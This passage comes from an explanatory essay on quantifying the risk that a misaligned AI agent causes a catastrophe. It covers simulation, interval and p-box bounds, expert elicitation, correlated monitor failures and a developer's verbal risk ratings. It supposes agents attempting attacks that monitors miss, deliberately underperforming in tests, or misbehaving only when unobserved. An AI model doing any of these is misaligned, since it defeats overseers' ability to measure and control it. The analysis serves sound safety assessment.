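The simulation then works as follows:

1. Draw one value for each input from its distribution.
2. Multiply the values to get the expected count λ, and convert it to a probability with 1 − e^(−λ).
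3. Record the probability and start again, for example 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 500 leaves the 90% range.

One draw might consist of 1,200 opportunities, an attempt rate of 2%, a miss rate of 3%, a discount of 3 and an attack success rate of 8%. That gives an expected count of 0.17 and a probability of 16%. (In about 1 draw in 135, the miss rate times the discount exceeds 100%, and the program has to cap it. The cap hardly affects the results.)

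Across all draws, the median probability is 9.5%, the same as before, but the 90% range is 0.9% to 69%. The mean is about 18%, much higher than the median, because a draw can be at most 9.5 percentage points below the median but can be 90 points above it. The risk is above 50% in about a tenth of the draws, and those draws contribute about two-fifths of the mean.

A company that enters its best guesses and reports 9.5% is reporting the median. The probability of catastrophe averaged over the company's uncertainty is 18%. The company could also report a cautious upper value or a lenient lower one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this choice as a matter of how pessimistic the analyst wants to be.

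With 10,000 draws, the simulated mean will usually be within half a percentage point of the exact mean. More draws would reduce that error, but they wouldn't narrow the 0.9% to 69% range, which comes from the company's uncertainty about the inputs.

### Keeping ignorance apart from chance

Each draw above produces a probability, not an outcome, so the spread of the results comes only from parameter uncertainty. A two-level simulation also includes chance. The outer loop draws a set of inputs, and the inner loop simulates the year many times with those inputs fixed, recording whether a catastrophe happens. With the draw described above, about 159 of 1,000 simulated years would end in catastrophe, while the next set of inputs might give 20 or 600.

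The inner loop is unnecessary for the basic formula, since 1 − e^(−λ) gives the exact probability. It is useful when no simple formula exists, for example if the agent waits for weak points while the reviewers get tired and the company may shut the agent down at any moment.

A simpler program could draw new inputs for every simulated year and record only whether that year ended in catastrophe. It would also produce 18%, but its output would look the same for a company that knows its risk is exactly 18% as for this one, whose risk could be below 1% or above 50%. The difference between the companies matters because only this one could learn much about its risk from further tests.

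The December 2025 methodology by Murray and colleagues, the most detailed current method for AI, uses a single loop that draws a value for every parameter and then calculates the result without simulating outcomes. They list the two-level version as a possible extension, which they left out to keep the method simple.

### A shortcut with logarithms

For a formula that only multiplies, an analyst can find the range of the expected count without a computer. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and when independent quantities are added, their variances add too. If input i is uncertain by a factor of Fᵢ either way, and all the inputs are lognormal, the factor F for the product is therefore given by

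log F = √((log F₁)² + (log F₂)² + … + (log F₅)²)

The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and its square is 1.21. Five of these squares add up to 6.03, the square root of that sum is 2.46, and e^2.46 is about 12. The expected count of 0.1 therefore has a 90% range from 0.0086 to 1.17, and converting both ends to probabilities gives 0.9% and 69%.

Multiplying the five factors of 3 would give 243, which is far too wide for independent inputs. All five inputs would have to be at or above the top of their ranges together, which has a 1 in 3.2 million chance. Usually some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

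The shortcut doesn't give the mean probability, which is 18%. Inserting the mean expected count, about 0.3, into the formula gives 26%. This is too high for the same reason that inserting an average risk per task overstated the risk of a long deployment.

### Which input to measure first

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result. Suppose the company spends its whole testing budget on one input and narrows its uncertainty from a factor of 3 to 1.2. The overall factor falls only from about 12 to 9. Even perfect knowledge of that input would leave a factor of 9, because the other four are as uncertain as before.

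Narrowing one input helps much more when that input is more uncertain than the rest. Suppose the company knows the attempt rate only to within a factor of 30, which is plausible given how hard it is to measure, and the other four inputs to within a factor of 3. The overall factor is then 57, and the attempt rate accounts for 71% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Narrowing the attempt rate from a factor of 30 to 10 would reduce the overall factor to 24, whereas measuring all four other inputs perfectly would only reduce it to 30. The company should therefore start with the attempt rate, even if the miss rate is easier to test.

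The answer depends on the model as well as the inputs. For example, if the company would shut the agent down the first time it caught an attempt, measuring the attempt rate more precisely would be largely wasted effort.

Analysts can also use logarithms to divide a change in risk among its inputs. If the attempt rate doubles and the attack success rate rises eightfold, the expected count rises sixteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, the attempt rate accounts for a quarter of that rise and the success rate for three-quarters, because 16 is 2^4, the product of 2^1 and 2^3. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine types of AI-assisted cyberattack. None of its four main factors (the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage) contributed most to the change in every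 case. Analysts therefore can't assume that the input that mattered most in one deployment will matter most in another.

A sensitivity analysis can also partly check the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests testing whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different people supply the estimates. A stable ranking indicates that the model is consistent, although a consistent model can still be wrong.

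### When the inputs err together

The factor of 12 is calculated on the assumption that an error in one input gives no information about errors in the others. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models are built on this assumption, although it is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system's abilities tend to improve together, so an agent that is better at attacking is probably also better at avoiding detection.

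The five inputs form ten pairs, and the inputs in each pair may be linked. The table shows the results for the invented deployment if the logarithms of the inputs have the same correlation in every pair. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means that the inputs are always too high or too low together.

| Correlation | Factor for the expected count | 90% range for the probability | Mean probability |
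|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.9% to 69% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 27 | 0.4% to 93% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 0.1% to over 99% | 27% |
| 1 | 243 | 0.04% to practically 100% | 31% |

The median is 9.5% in every row, so a company that looked only at its best guess would see no difference. Even a correlation of 0.2, which would be hard to detect in practice, more than doubles the factor.

Links between inputs can also narrow the range. For example, the more selective an agent is, the lower the attempt rate and the higher the miss rate. If errors in these two rates always cancelled exactly, and the other three inputs were independent, the factor would fall from 12 to 6.7.

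An analyst who can name the cause of a link between inputs can add that cause to the model as an uncertain quantity. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent deliberately underperforms in tests, and that if it does, the true attempt rate, miss rate and attack success rate are each three times the measured values. The probability of catastrophe would be 93% in that case and 9.5% otherwise, or about 14% overall. Murray and colleagues expect that such a cause, if included, would outweigh every other parameter, because it would make all their risk models underestimate the risk at once.

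Their own method includes some links through shared causes but leaves out others, such as the tendency for more people to attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed. Each added link requires another number, and Jackson and colleagues warn that these numbers can be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

### Where the distributions come from

The ranges in the example are invented, but a real company could estimate some of them from tests. Ten misses in 200 staged attacks gave a 95% range of 2.4% to 9.0% for the miss rate, which is narrower than the factor of 3 assumed here. A Bayesian analyst would instead draw from the posterior distribution, which would depend heavily on the prior if the data contained no failures. Past deployments can supply a distribution for the transfer discount, as in the hypothetical case where the discounts of ten earlier models put the next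 model's discount between 0.4 and 10.

These sources measure different things. Jackson and colleagues consider tests most useful for showing that an AI system can do something, and less useful for showing how often that ability would matter in practice. Incident records come from real use, but companies may not report their failures, and the reports often omit which tools the AI used. Where neither source is enough, analysts ask experts.

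Murray and colleagues use a structured procedure for this. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the true value lies between the first two. The experts discuss their reasons as a group and revise their estimates separately. They don't have to agree. The analysts then fit a distribution to each expert's answers, normally a beta distribution for a probability. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, they use a stretched version of the beta distribution, with mean

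(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values are the limits of the fitted distribution, not the expert's own figures.

In each draw, the simulation takes all its values from one expert. Suppose one expert puts all five inputs in the invented example at a third of the company's guesses, and another puts them all at three times those guesses. Choosing an expert at random for each draw gives an average risk of 50%, because the first expert's figures imply a risk of almost zero and the second's imply near certainty. Choosing an expert separately for each input gives only 27%, because it creates many combinations that neither expert believes, in which one expert's pessimism offsets the other's optimism.

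In the cyber study, nine cybersecurity experts used this procedure to make 50 estimates each about one type of ransomware attack. They disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. The study also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when her best guess was further from the group's average, since an expert who disagrees with everyone else has reason to be less sure. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some gave narrow ranges for unusual estimates, though the group's average could also be wrong.

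The resulting distribution of total risk was very skewed, with its mean above the 75th percentile. The same is true of the expected count in the invented example, where the 75th percentile is 0.27 and the mean is about 0.3.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model play various experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. It gave narrower ranges, which would make a risk figure look more certain than human experts think it is. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to estimate the dangers of AI is circular, and that a more capable model might bias its answers.

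Expert estimates are hard to check when the catastrophe has never happened. In one small test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cyberattack model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, he knew that some values might be false, and experts can draw on a long record of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their cyber study at this stage.

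### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A simulation varies the inputs but not the formula, so no draw will include a route to catastrophe that the formula omits. Some risk models contain a "leak" term for unmodelled causes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity while acknowledging its importance. Adding an expected count of 0.02 for unknown routes would raise the invented company's risk only from 9.5% to 11.3%. If the company had cut the calculated expected count to 0.001, the same leak would raise its risk from 0.1% to 2.1%.

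The problem is probably greater for loss of control than for hacking. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that cyber risk models can use a standard list of attack steps and decades of data on real attacks. It considers methods that look for hazards in how people and safeguards interact. Some of these hazards build up through ordinary variation in how people work, without any single safeguard failing. A model that multiplies the probabilities of separate steps may have no step that covers such a hazard.

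Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general objection. A calculated risk is really the probability of catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe with a flawed argument. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

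The correction matters only when the calculated risk is low. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the invented company's analysis is seriously flawed, and that the risk is 30% if it is. The overall risk rises from 9.5% to 10.5%, a tiny increase compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. But suppose the company adds safeguards until its calculated risk is 0.01%. With the same 5% chance of a flaw, and a risk of only 2% if there is one, the overall risk is 0.11%, eleven times the calculated figure. Measuring the inputs more precisely would no longer help much. The company would have to make its analysis more reliable or make a mistake in it less dangerous.

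Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a calculation error is the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An analyst who multiplies a number of commands by an attempt rate per task makes the same kind of mistake. Their example of a model error is a 1954 nuclear test that released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction. An analyst would make a model error by assuming that a company will shut down an agent after catching it, if the company would actually keep it running.

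Such errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A paper can also contain a serious error without anyone retracting it. AI risk models are much newer than the methods of medical research, so they are presumably more likely to contain a serious flaw.

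One of their cases was a safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. The analysis put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year, but nobody knew during those five years that the mistake was harmless.

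If the estimated risk is one in a billion, nearly any error that matters will raise it, because the figure has almost no room to fall. For a figure like 9.5%, a flaw in the argument may be as likely to make the true risk lower as higher. The main difficulty is choosing the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues call the hardest term to estimate. An analyst can get almost any answer by changing that term, so the formula is more useful for showing that a very low figure is unsupported than for providing a replacement.

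One way to guard against a flawed argument is to have several independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. For example, one argument that an AI agent won't cause a catastrophe might be that overseers would catch it trying, and another might be that it lacks the access to do serious harm. Two arguments that depend on the same tests give less protection, because one bad test could undermine both.

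### Averaging over models

When analysts can specify the rival models, they can average over them in the same way that they average over inputs. The invented company has two, with a risk of 9.5% if it leaves the agent running after each catch and 1.1% if it stops at the first. An analyst who considers the two equally likely gets

0.5 × 9.5% + 0.5 × 1.1% = 5.3%

If she is 90% confident that the company would stop, the average is 1.9%, and half of that comes from the 10% chance that it wouldn't.

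These averages still treat the inputs as exact. If every input is uncertain by a factor of 3, the mean risk is 18% if the company continues and about 3% if it stops, so weighting the two cases equally gives about 11%. The analyst has to include uncertainty about the inputs as well as about whether the company continues, because leaving out the input uncertainty halves the answer here.

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how well it has predicted past outcomes. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where the method has produced well-calibrated probabilities. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but an AI company can't score its models on catastrophes that have never happened. The company can sometimes test the assumption on which the models differ. Here, it would learn more by measuring how often a catch leads to a shutdown than by refining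 either calculation.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreeing on which measures work best may matter more than agreeing on the size of the risk. In the invented deployment, halving the miss rate roughly halves the risk in both models, to 4.9% in the first, where the company continues, and 0.5% in the second, where it stops. Halving the attempt rate has the same effect in the first model but almost none in the second. If the two measures cost the same, the company can choose to lower the miss rate through better oversight without first deciding which model is right.

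## What can be concluded without assuming distributions or independence?

The simulation's average risk of 18% depends on assuming that the inputs are lognormally distributed and independent, and the invented company might struggle to defend either assumption. Without them, the company can't calculate a single probability, but it can still calculate bounds on the probability.

### Interval arithmetic

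In interval arithmetic, the analyst gives each input a lowest and a highest possible value and makes no claim about which values in between are likelier. To multiply two ranges of positive numbers, she multiplies the low ends together and the high ends together:

[a, b] × [c, d] = [a × c, b × d]

Suppose the company knows only that each of its five inputs is within a factor of 3 of the best guess. The limits for the expected count are then

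lowest: 333 × 0.33% × (1.7% × 0.67) × 3.3% ≈ 0.0004

highest: 3,000 × 3% × (15% × 6) × 30% ≈ 24

so the probability of catastrophe is somewhere between 0.04% and nearly 100%.

Links between the inputs don't change this range, because it covers every combination of values. The simulation with perfectly linked inputs gave the same endpoints, but as the ends of a 90% range rather than absolute limits.

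However, they are only as reliable as the input ranges. If the company is 90% sure of each range, the chance that all five contain the true values could be as low as 50%. Each range has a 10% chance of being wrong, and in the worst case no two are wrong at the same time, so the chances of error add up to 50%.

Interval arithmetic can also give too wide a range when the same uncertain number appears more than once in a formula. Suppose a deployment has two independent routes to catastrophe, with probabilities a and b that are each between 20% and 60%. The probability of at least one catastrophe is a + b − ab. Calculating this one operation at a time gives a range of 4% to 116%, because the calculation uses the low value of a in one place and the high value in another. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National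 Laboratories by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), recommends rewriting the formula as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where each number appears once. This gives the correct range, 36% to 84%.

### Probability boxes

A company usually knows more about an input than its minimum and maximum, but too little to justify one exact distribution. A probability box, or p-box, can represent this partial knowledge. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) defines it by two curves. For any value x, one curve gives the lowest possible probability that the quantity is at most x, and the other gives the highest. The true distribution can be any that stays between them. If the two curves coincide, the p-box is an ordinary distribution, and if the analyst knows only the minimum and maximum, it is an interval.

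For example, suppose the company trusts its lognormal distributions and trusts that its inputs are independent, but thinks its best guess for the attempt rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%. Simulating both extremes gives a chance of between 4% and 20% that the risk of catastrophe exceeds one half. The original simulation, with a best guess of 1%, gave about 10%.

A p-box can also come from a single fact. If an expert gives only a mean of 1% for the attempt rate, the true rate has at most a 10% chance of being 10% or higher, because a greater chance would by itself push the mean above 1%.

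Robust Bayesian analysis also produces p-boxes by updating a set of priors instead of one and keeping the full range of answers. After 300 clean test runs, the four priors compared earlier gave probabilities between 0.04% and 99% for a failure in the next 30,000 runs. A robust analysis that included all four would have to report at least that range.

P-boxes can also allow for unknown links between inputs. Take two lognormal inputs that each have a 5% chance of being more than three times their best guess. The chance that their product is more than nine times its best guess is 1% if they are independent and 5% if they always rise and fall together. If the link is unknown, the chance could be as high as 10%. In the worst case, one input is only moderately high whenever the other is extremely high, so more combinations exceed the threshold. Repeating a simulation with different correlations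 would therefore miss the worst case, and Ferson and colleagues warn against relying on this method.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that ignorance matters much more than chance in questions about AI catastrophe, and that a single probability hides that ignorance. It uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank.

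"Belief" measures the evidence for an outcome, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence against it. If one side of a die shows a star, two sides show something else, and three are hidden, the belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. If you also assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn writes such assessments as a triplet of certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The same method can describe an incomplete audit. Suppose the invented company finds that 700 of its 1,000 opportunities are fully monitored and 50 are unmonitored, but can't establish the status of the other 250. Without guessing about those 250, it can put the belief that a randomly chosen opportunity is unmonitored at 5% and the plausibility at 30%. If overseers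 catch every attempt at monitored points and none elsewhere, the agent's ten attempts a year lead to a risk of between 5% and 26%.

Lohn argues against using a single probability because very different states of knowledge can produce the same one. He converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the certainty for an event by the total certainty for and against it. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 25%. An expert with the first triplet has strong evidence against catastrophe. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, and the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%.

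Conversely, people with very different probabilities might agree about the evidence for catastrophe. In a study that Lohn cites, a concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have had a belief of 0.05% and differed only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts this, given the arguments they made, but nobody had asked the questions that would settle it. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

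Combining experts is harder. The table uses Lohn's example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe:

| What the experts think about the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certain of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules multiply the experts' certainties. Dempster's rule then discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's counts those combinations as ignorance. Both assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have judged the same evidence, Lohn suggests a kind of geometric average, which here would give about 17%. He acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

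### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would say that probability can handle the partly seen die perfectly well. If s is the probability that a hidden side has a star, the probability of rolling one is

(1 + 3s) / 6

Belief is the value of this formula when s is 0, and plausibility is its value when s is 1. Setting s to 1/3 gives Lohn's probability of 1/3, and setting it to 1/2 gives 42%. Choosing s takes judgement, but so does any decision about the die. Someone who accepts an even bet on a star is acting as if s were at least 2/3, even if she won't name a value. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent is in a similar position.

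Bayesians can also represent ignorance without a new theory, by giving the unknown risk a distribution, as the simulation did. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) favour probability because it lets them treat test data and expert judgement in one consistent way.

Lohn accepts that distributions are better than single numbers, but objects that their shape is rarely justified. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can also answer the argument from betting. Ferson and colleagues describe a view on which a person's lower probability is the most she would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens. At prices between her lower and upper probabilities, she may reasonably refuse both to buy and to sell. A company can similarly refuse to deploy until it knows more. It can then use the interval, but only by adding a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear, and a rule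 of waiting may have large downsides.

The Bayesian reply seems right that a final decision requires some judgement about what nobody has observed, but that doesn't make the judgement reliable. Reporting the interval next to the probability shows readers how much of the answer came from evidence and how much from the choice of s.

### What 95% confidence leaves open

A safety case may claim 95% confidence that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. The average risk could still be about 5%, because the claim leaves a 5% chance that the risk is higher and sets no limit on how much higher.

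Bloomfield and colleagues derive the worst case as follows. Let y be the claimed limit and x the doubt, meaning the probability that the true risk is above y. If the claim is right, the risk is at most y. If it is wrong, the risk could be anything up to 1. The average risk therefore can't be higher than

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0001, the bound is 5.01%, and almost all of it comes from the doubt, x. Claiming a limit of 1 in a million with the same confidence would reduce the bound only to 5.0001%. Even if the 95% confidence consisted of 90% confidence that the agent poses no risk at all and 5% that its risk is above zero but within the limit, the bound would still be just over 5%.

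To keep the average risk below a target, both the doubt and the claimed limit must be smaller than the target. The table shows the confidence needed when the safety case claims a limit ten times stricter than the target:

| Target for the average risk | Claimed limit | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.991% |
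| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 99.99991% |

For a target of 1 in 100,000, the expert would have to be more than 99.999% confident. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

The argument resembles the one by Ord and colleagues about flawed calculations, except that it sets the risk to 100% whenever the claim is wrong. An analyst can use a lower figure if she can defend it. If she is 95% confident in her limit of 1 in 10,000 and certain that the true risk is at most 100 times higher, the average risk is at most 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. Bloomfield and colleagues consider claims like this harder to defend. An AI company might be able to defend one if it has a separate safeguard that limits the damage even when the rest of its argument fails.

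The doubt also raises the average in less extreme cases. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge how often a safety system would fail when needed. Three gave very high failure rates. The others were about 90% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100, but the average failure rate implied by their answers was about 1 in 100. This fits the researchers' description of how safety assessors behave when they are unsure of the evidence, which is to credit a system with a lower safety level than the evidence indicates.

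For cases where doubt dominates, one proposal supplements the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable by also requiring developers to be as confident as reasonably practicable that their claims are true. A company could satisfy this requirement by testing and checking its argument further, even if it changed nothing about the agent. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence through logical soundness, the search for counterarguments, and residual risks, as well as probability.

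### Safeguards that fail together

If two monitors each miss 5% of attempts and their misses are independent, an attempt gets past both 0.25% of the time. Without that assumption, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. It is zero if each monitor catches everything the other misses, and 5% if both miss exactly the same attempts. Ferson and colleagues give the general limits for two events with probabilities a and b, which go back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

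lowest: a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

highest: the smaller of a and b

If the analyst can argue that a miss by one monitor never makes a miss by the other less likely, the lower limit rises to 0.25%, the value if the monitors were independent. The upper limit stays at 5%, and adding a third monitor with the same miss rate wouldn't lower it. The same limits apply to arguments in a safety case, so if two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed could be as high as 10%.

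Safeguards can fail together even if different people build them without any contact. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to* *Coincident Errors*, a NASA report, explain why. For each possible input to a program, let θ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

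average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence implies, because the versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

The result also applies to monitors if θ is the probability that a monitor misses a particular attempt. Suppose θ follows the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. Its average is 5% and its variance is 0.00226, so the joint miss rate is 0.05² + 0.00226, or 0.48%. The table compares this with other distributions of θ with the same average. The last column applies the usual transfer discount of 2 to the joint miss rate in the invented deployment.

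| How difficulty varies | Two monitors miss | Three monitors miss | Risk for the year with two monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts equally hard | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Beta distribution (1, 19) | 0.48% | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| Beta distribution (0.1, 1.9) | 1.8% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| 5% impossible to catch, the rest always caught | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |

In the second row, the first monitor misses 5% of attempts, the second misses 9.5% of those the first missed, and the third misses 14% of those both missed. Each monitor checks a set of attempts that is harder to catch than the set before.

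The last column may be too optimistic, because the company measured its discount on a single safeguard. If real attempts were twice as likely as staged ones to get past each of two independent monitors, the chance that both miss an attempt would quadruple, from 0.25% to 1%.

How the company combines the monitors also matters. Eckhardt and Lee studied systems in which several versions decide by majority vote. If three monitors each have a 60% chance of missing a particular attempt, a majority of them misses it 65% of the time, so on the hardest attempts voting is worse than using one monitor.

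Two monitors are less likely to miss the same attempt if different attempts are hard for each to catch. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to versions developed by different methods and finds that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula. Because a covariance can be negative, two sufficiently different monitors could both miss an attempt less often than if they failed independently. This is less likely for two monitors based on similar language models, since similar training may make the same attempts hard for both to catch.

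A company can estimate how often both monitors miss the same attack by running the same staged attacks past each. If none of 200 attacks gets past both, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is 1.5%, well below the 5% that was possible before the test. Proving that the monitors are independent takes far more testing. Over 10,000 attacks, the company would expect 25 joint misses if the monitors were independent and 48 under the beta(1, 19) distribution.

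### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A range from 0.04% to nearly 100% is of limited use to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent. If a regulator allowed a risk of at most 1%, the range would include both acceptable and unacceptable values. With every input uncertain by a factor of 3, interval arithmetic alone could show that the deployment met this limit only if the best guess for the risk were about 1 in 24,000 or lower.

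Ferson and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty often grows a lot once an analyst stops assuming independence. Partial knowledge of how the inputs depend on each other, such as the sign of the dependence or even the correlation, may do little to reduce it. They would still start with no assumptions about dependence and add them only as evidence or theory supports them. If the result is too uncertain for a decision, the company has a reason to collect more data. Starting with independence reverses the burden of proof, because the analyst keeps the assumption unless someone finds evidence against it.

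Wide ranges can also hide the fact that one option is clearly better than another. Suppose the company could remove half of the agent's opportunities. The other four inputs have the same true values with or without the change, so the expected count would halve whatever those values are. But the range for the risk would be 0.04% to nearly 100% before the change and 0.02% to nearly 100% afterwards, which looks like no improvement. Comparing the two ranges repeats the mistake of using one uncertain number twice, because it lets the shared inputs take different values in the two cases.

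The company doesn't have to treat every input the same way. It might have enough evidence to defend independent lognormal distributions for the number of opportunities, the miss rate and the attack success rate, but know only that the attempt rate is between 0.33% and 3% and that the transfer discount is between 0.67 and 6. Its average risk is then between about 2% and 59%. That whole range is above the regulator's 1% limit, so the deployment fails wherever the attempt rate and transfer discount lie within their ranges.

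## How do developers and reviewers state the risk today?

Anthropic states its overall risk verdicts in words. Three of its 2026 ratings concern the risk that its models' own misaligned actions lead to a catastrophe. The *Sabotage Risk Report* rates Claude Opus 4.6, the *Alignment Risk Update* rates Claude Mythos Preview, and the August *Risk Report* rates Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

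| Month | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

If "very low" covers everything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the risk can rise a hundredfold and keep the same label. In April Anthropic added a phrase to report a rise, but the phrase doesn't indicate how large the rise is.

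### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

In the August report, Anthropic bases the rating on a formula that defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations minus the harm its safeguards prevent. A computation is misaligned, whether or not anyone can observe it, if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow.

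Expected harm depends on how bad a catastrophe is as well as how likely it is. If every catastrophe counted as one unit of harm, it would be the same as the expected count λ. Anthropic divides the total into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from unintended misalignment that does harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as undermining safety research. Uncovered risk comes from unintended misalignment that does harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI introduced on purpose, for instance by tampering with training data.

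Uncovered risk, like the "leak" term in a simulation, accounts for causes that nobody has modelled. Anthropic argues that this risk is low because the list of eight pathways is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees because, he says, Anthropic knew about those pathways when it designed its defences, so their success against them is weak evidence of how well they would work against a ninth.

Anthropic then divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour on a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should normally reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic limits both unknown kinds to "severe" cases, which could contribute to one of the eight pathways. For each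 kind,

risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

The claims in the report rate these factors as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat likely |
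| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for probability and harm together) | See left | Likely |

Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misbehavior than about pervasive misbehavior. Mowshowitz doubts that this distinction is a good guide to danger, because a model could misbehave only when it is sure nobody is testing it, and such a model might be more dangerous than one that misbehaves everywhere.

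The first factor has no counterpart in the invented company's formula, which starts from a number of opportunities and an attempt rate. Anthropic first asks whether the model has a dangerous tendency at all. If it does, every copy of the model has it, so the tasks share one unknown risk. The last factor combines all the steps from monitoring to human response, which GovAI wants companies to report separately.

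### Multiplying words

Three readers could accept all of Anthropic's claims about covered risk and still disagree about how large that risk is. In this illustration, every catastrophe is equally bad, so the harm factor is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes. A rating of "high" counts as 100%, and so does the factor without a rating.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
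| "Low", or the share left if mitigation is "likely" | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| "Very low" | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Share left if mitigation is "somewhat likely" | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Covered risk | 0.03% | 2.3% | 10% |

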